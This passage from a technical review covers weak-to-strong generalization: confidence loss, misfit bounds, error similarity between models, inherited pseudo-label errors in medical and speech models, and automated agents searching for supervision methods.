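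The student therefore copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes but reinforces more of its own. When the two models disagree on yes/no questions, the more accurate one is right most of the time, so the loss should help a student that is already more accurate than its supervisor and harm one that isn't.

The results broadly fit this reasoning. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because students copied fewer of its mistakes. In the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula above means that the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

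The method needs a short list of classes in known proportions, so it doesn't suit chess moves or free text. For chess, Burns and colleagues instead used a chain of models, each labeling 50,000 new puzzles for a slightly larger one. This worked better than having a small model label puzzles for a much larger one directly, but in early tests it helped little on the language questions and not at all on the chatbot replies.

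### Predicting the gain from disagreement

Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the mistakes a student fails to copy determine how much it gains. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions. Their result is

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

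The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the supervisor's predictions are off by 3 units in a direction the student can reproduce and by 4 units in a perpendicular direction it can't. The supervisor's squared error is $9 + 16 = 25$. The student's best fit copies the first part and leaves out the second, so its squared misfit to the supervisor is 16 and its own squared error is 9. If the supervisor were instead off by 4 units in the first direction and 3 in the second, it would be just as accurate, but the student's squared error would be 16.

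The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and that the average of any two functions it can learn is also learnable. The second condition holds when only a network's last layer is trained. The theorem doesn't cover classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

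Misfit can match a student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain, as it did when Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had the stronger model label data for the weaker one. In their experiment on predicting a property of molecules, of eight supervisors, the one with the smallest difference between error and misfit produced the best student. That student's error was 1.07, above the 0.90 that the simple formula allows, so the ideal conditions did not quite hold. Calculating the supervisors' errors also required true labels.

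Misfit is known only after the student has trained. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a predictor that is available beforehand and measured how similar the two models' mistakes are:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. For two equally accurate models on such questions, $\kappa$ equals the correlation between their errors. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

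Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss. Less similar pairs gained more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. When they controlled for that difference, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

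| Average accuracy (%) | |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |

Goel and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the model trained on true labels got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong but the model trained on true labels was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied the other 28% of the supervisor's mistakes. Where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They conclude that the student also learned things from the supervisor that the other model had not learned from true labels. Some of these correct answers may be luck, though, since two training runs of the same model rarely make identical errors.

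In a comparison of 130 language models, the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend continues, models that label data for each other will provide less independent information.

### When later students inherited errors

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) measured the inheritance of errors more directly in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They had a pretrained medical model label images for smaller student networks, and compared its labels with true labels corrupted at random at the same rate. Each student also had 100 true labels. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

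| AUC | Share of labels wrong | Model's own errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

Random errors were much less harmful than systematic ones on the first two collections but more harmful on the third, where most of the diseases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, changing 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 7 correct positive labels and 280 false ones. The medical model's labels only distinguished normal from abnormal X-rays, but that was still informative about most of the diseases. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones at the same rate.

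On the tissue samples, students with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to the medical model's 0.84. Larger students still copied its errors, perhaps because they had no more medical knowledge than the smaller ones. The errors even affected a student that also had true labels. It scored 0.970 when trained on 5,000 true labels, but adding 50,000 of the model's labels lowered its score to 0.874. Xu and colleagues recommend adding pseudo-labels only if the labeling model scores higher than a student trained on the true labels alone. This rule was right in 39 of 42 comparisons.

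How many errors a student copies also depends on how it uses the labels. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), speech recognition students trained directly on faulty transcripts reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words. Students that wrote their own transcripts, and used the faulty ones only to score them, reproduced 68% of the wrong words in transcripts with one error and 27% in transcripts with more than ten. A student seldom makes exactly the teacher's mistakes by itself, so training seldom rewards them. This protection fails where the two models do make the same mistakes. *SIMIT* (2026) likewise warns that continued training on labels that share the model's errors reinforces those errors.

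Several newer methods compare the supervisor's labels with what the student already predicts. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers at Anthropic had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chatbot-reply task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong and combines this estimate with the student's initial answer, using the student's answer where the supervisor seems unreliable.

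This involves the same trade-off as the confidence loss and can fail in the same way. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming. Another, which relied heavily on the student's initial answers, worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where those answers were much worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method that had scored 0.78 gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents could also have their predictions scored against true labels without limit, so the search for methods depended on true labels even though the training did not.

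### What self-training research foreshadowed

Burns and colleagues themselves linked their work to earlier research. Their review of related work covers MixMatch and Mean Teacher, and they expected many semi-supervised methods to carry over. In an appendix, they compare the confidence loss to Lee's pseudo-labels and to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy penalty. They also cite Chen and colleagues' study of misleading features and Wei and colleagues' expansion theory as evidence that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. Charikar and colleagues cite the expansion theory too, along with Wang and Zhou's work on disagreement.

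Three findings carried over well:

- Students learn systematic errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives this for linear models, in which the student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the directions it learns and suppresses it elsewhere.
- Correcting errors takes information that the labels lack. McClosky and colleagues' parser got it from a reranker, while Burns and colleagues' students got it from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple network how a student can learn the easy part of a task from its teacher and keep what it already knows about the hard part.
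- Stopping early can help. Moniri and Hassani cite a proof that it is essential in one kind of network when the student is much wider than the teacher. In their own analysis, stronger regularization helps only if the teacher had too little. If the teacher already had enough, an ordinary student never beats it.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, the opposite of what experience with networks that memorized their own wrong pseudo-labels would have suggested. This is probably mainly because their students were more capable than the supervisor and already knew a great deal about the tasks. That advantage may be smaller when people supervise AI systems that are better than any person, because pretraining text contains many examples of human-level answers and few of anything better. The DINO experiment partly addresses this concern, since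 those students had never seen a class label and still recovered about half of the gap.

Several standard remedies did not reliably help here either. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the supervisor's most confident labels. This helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Averaging the student's weights, using stronger dropout and training for consistent answers to rephrased questions brought no clear improvement. These tests were preliminary and the methods were not fully tuned, so label selection may deserve another try. *Trust Functions* (2026) returns to it and describes the key challenge as identifying which of the supervisor's labels are correct.

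The older research therefore predicted how strong students would go wrong, but not that stronger students would copy less. It also offers little help when true labels are unavailable, because researchers used them to choose thresholds, detect drift and decide when to stop. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for linear students that unlimited unlabeled data can't always replace true labels. It constructs two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' answers are identical, but the supervisor that helps the student in one harms it in the other. A limited number of true labels can distinguish the two situations. If people can't judge even a few of a system's answers, they need other evidence, such as the results of running code it wrote.
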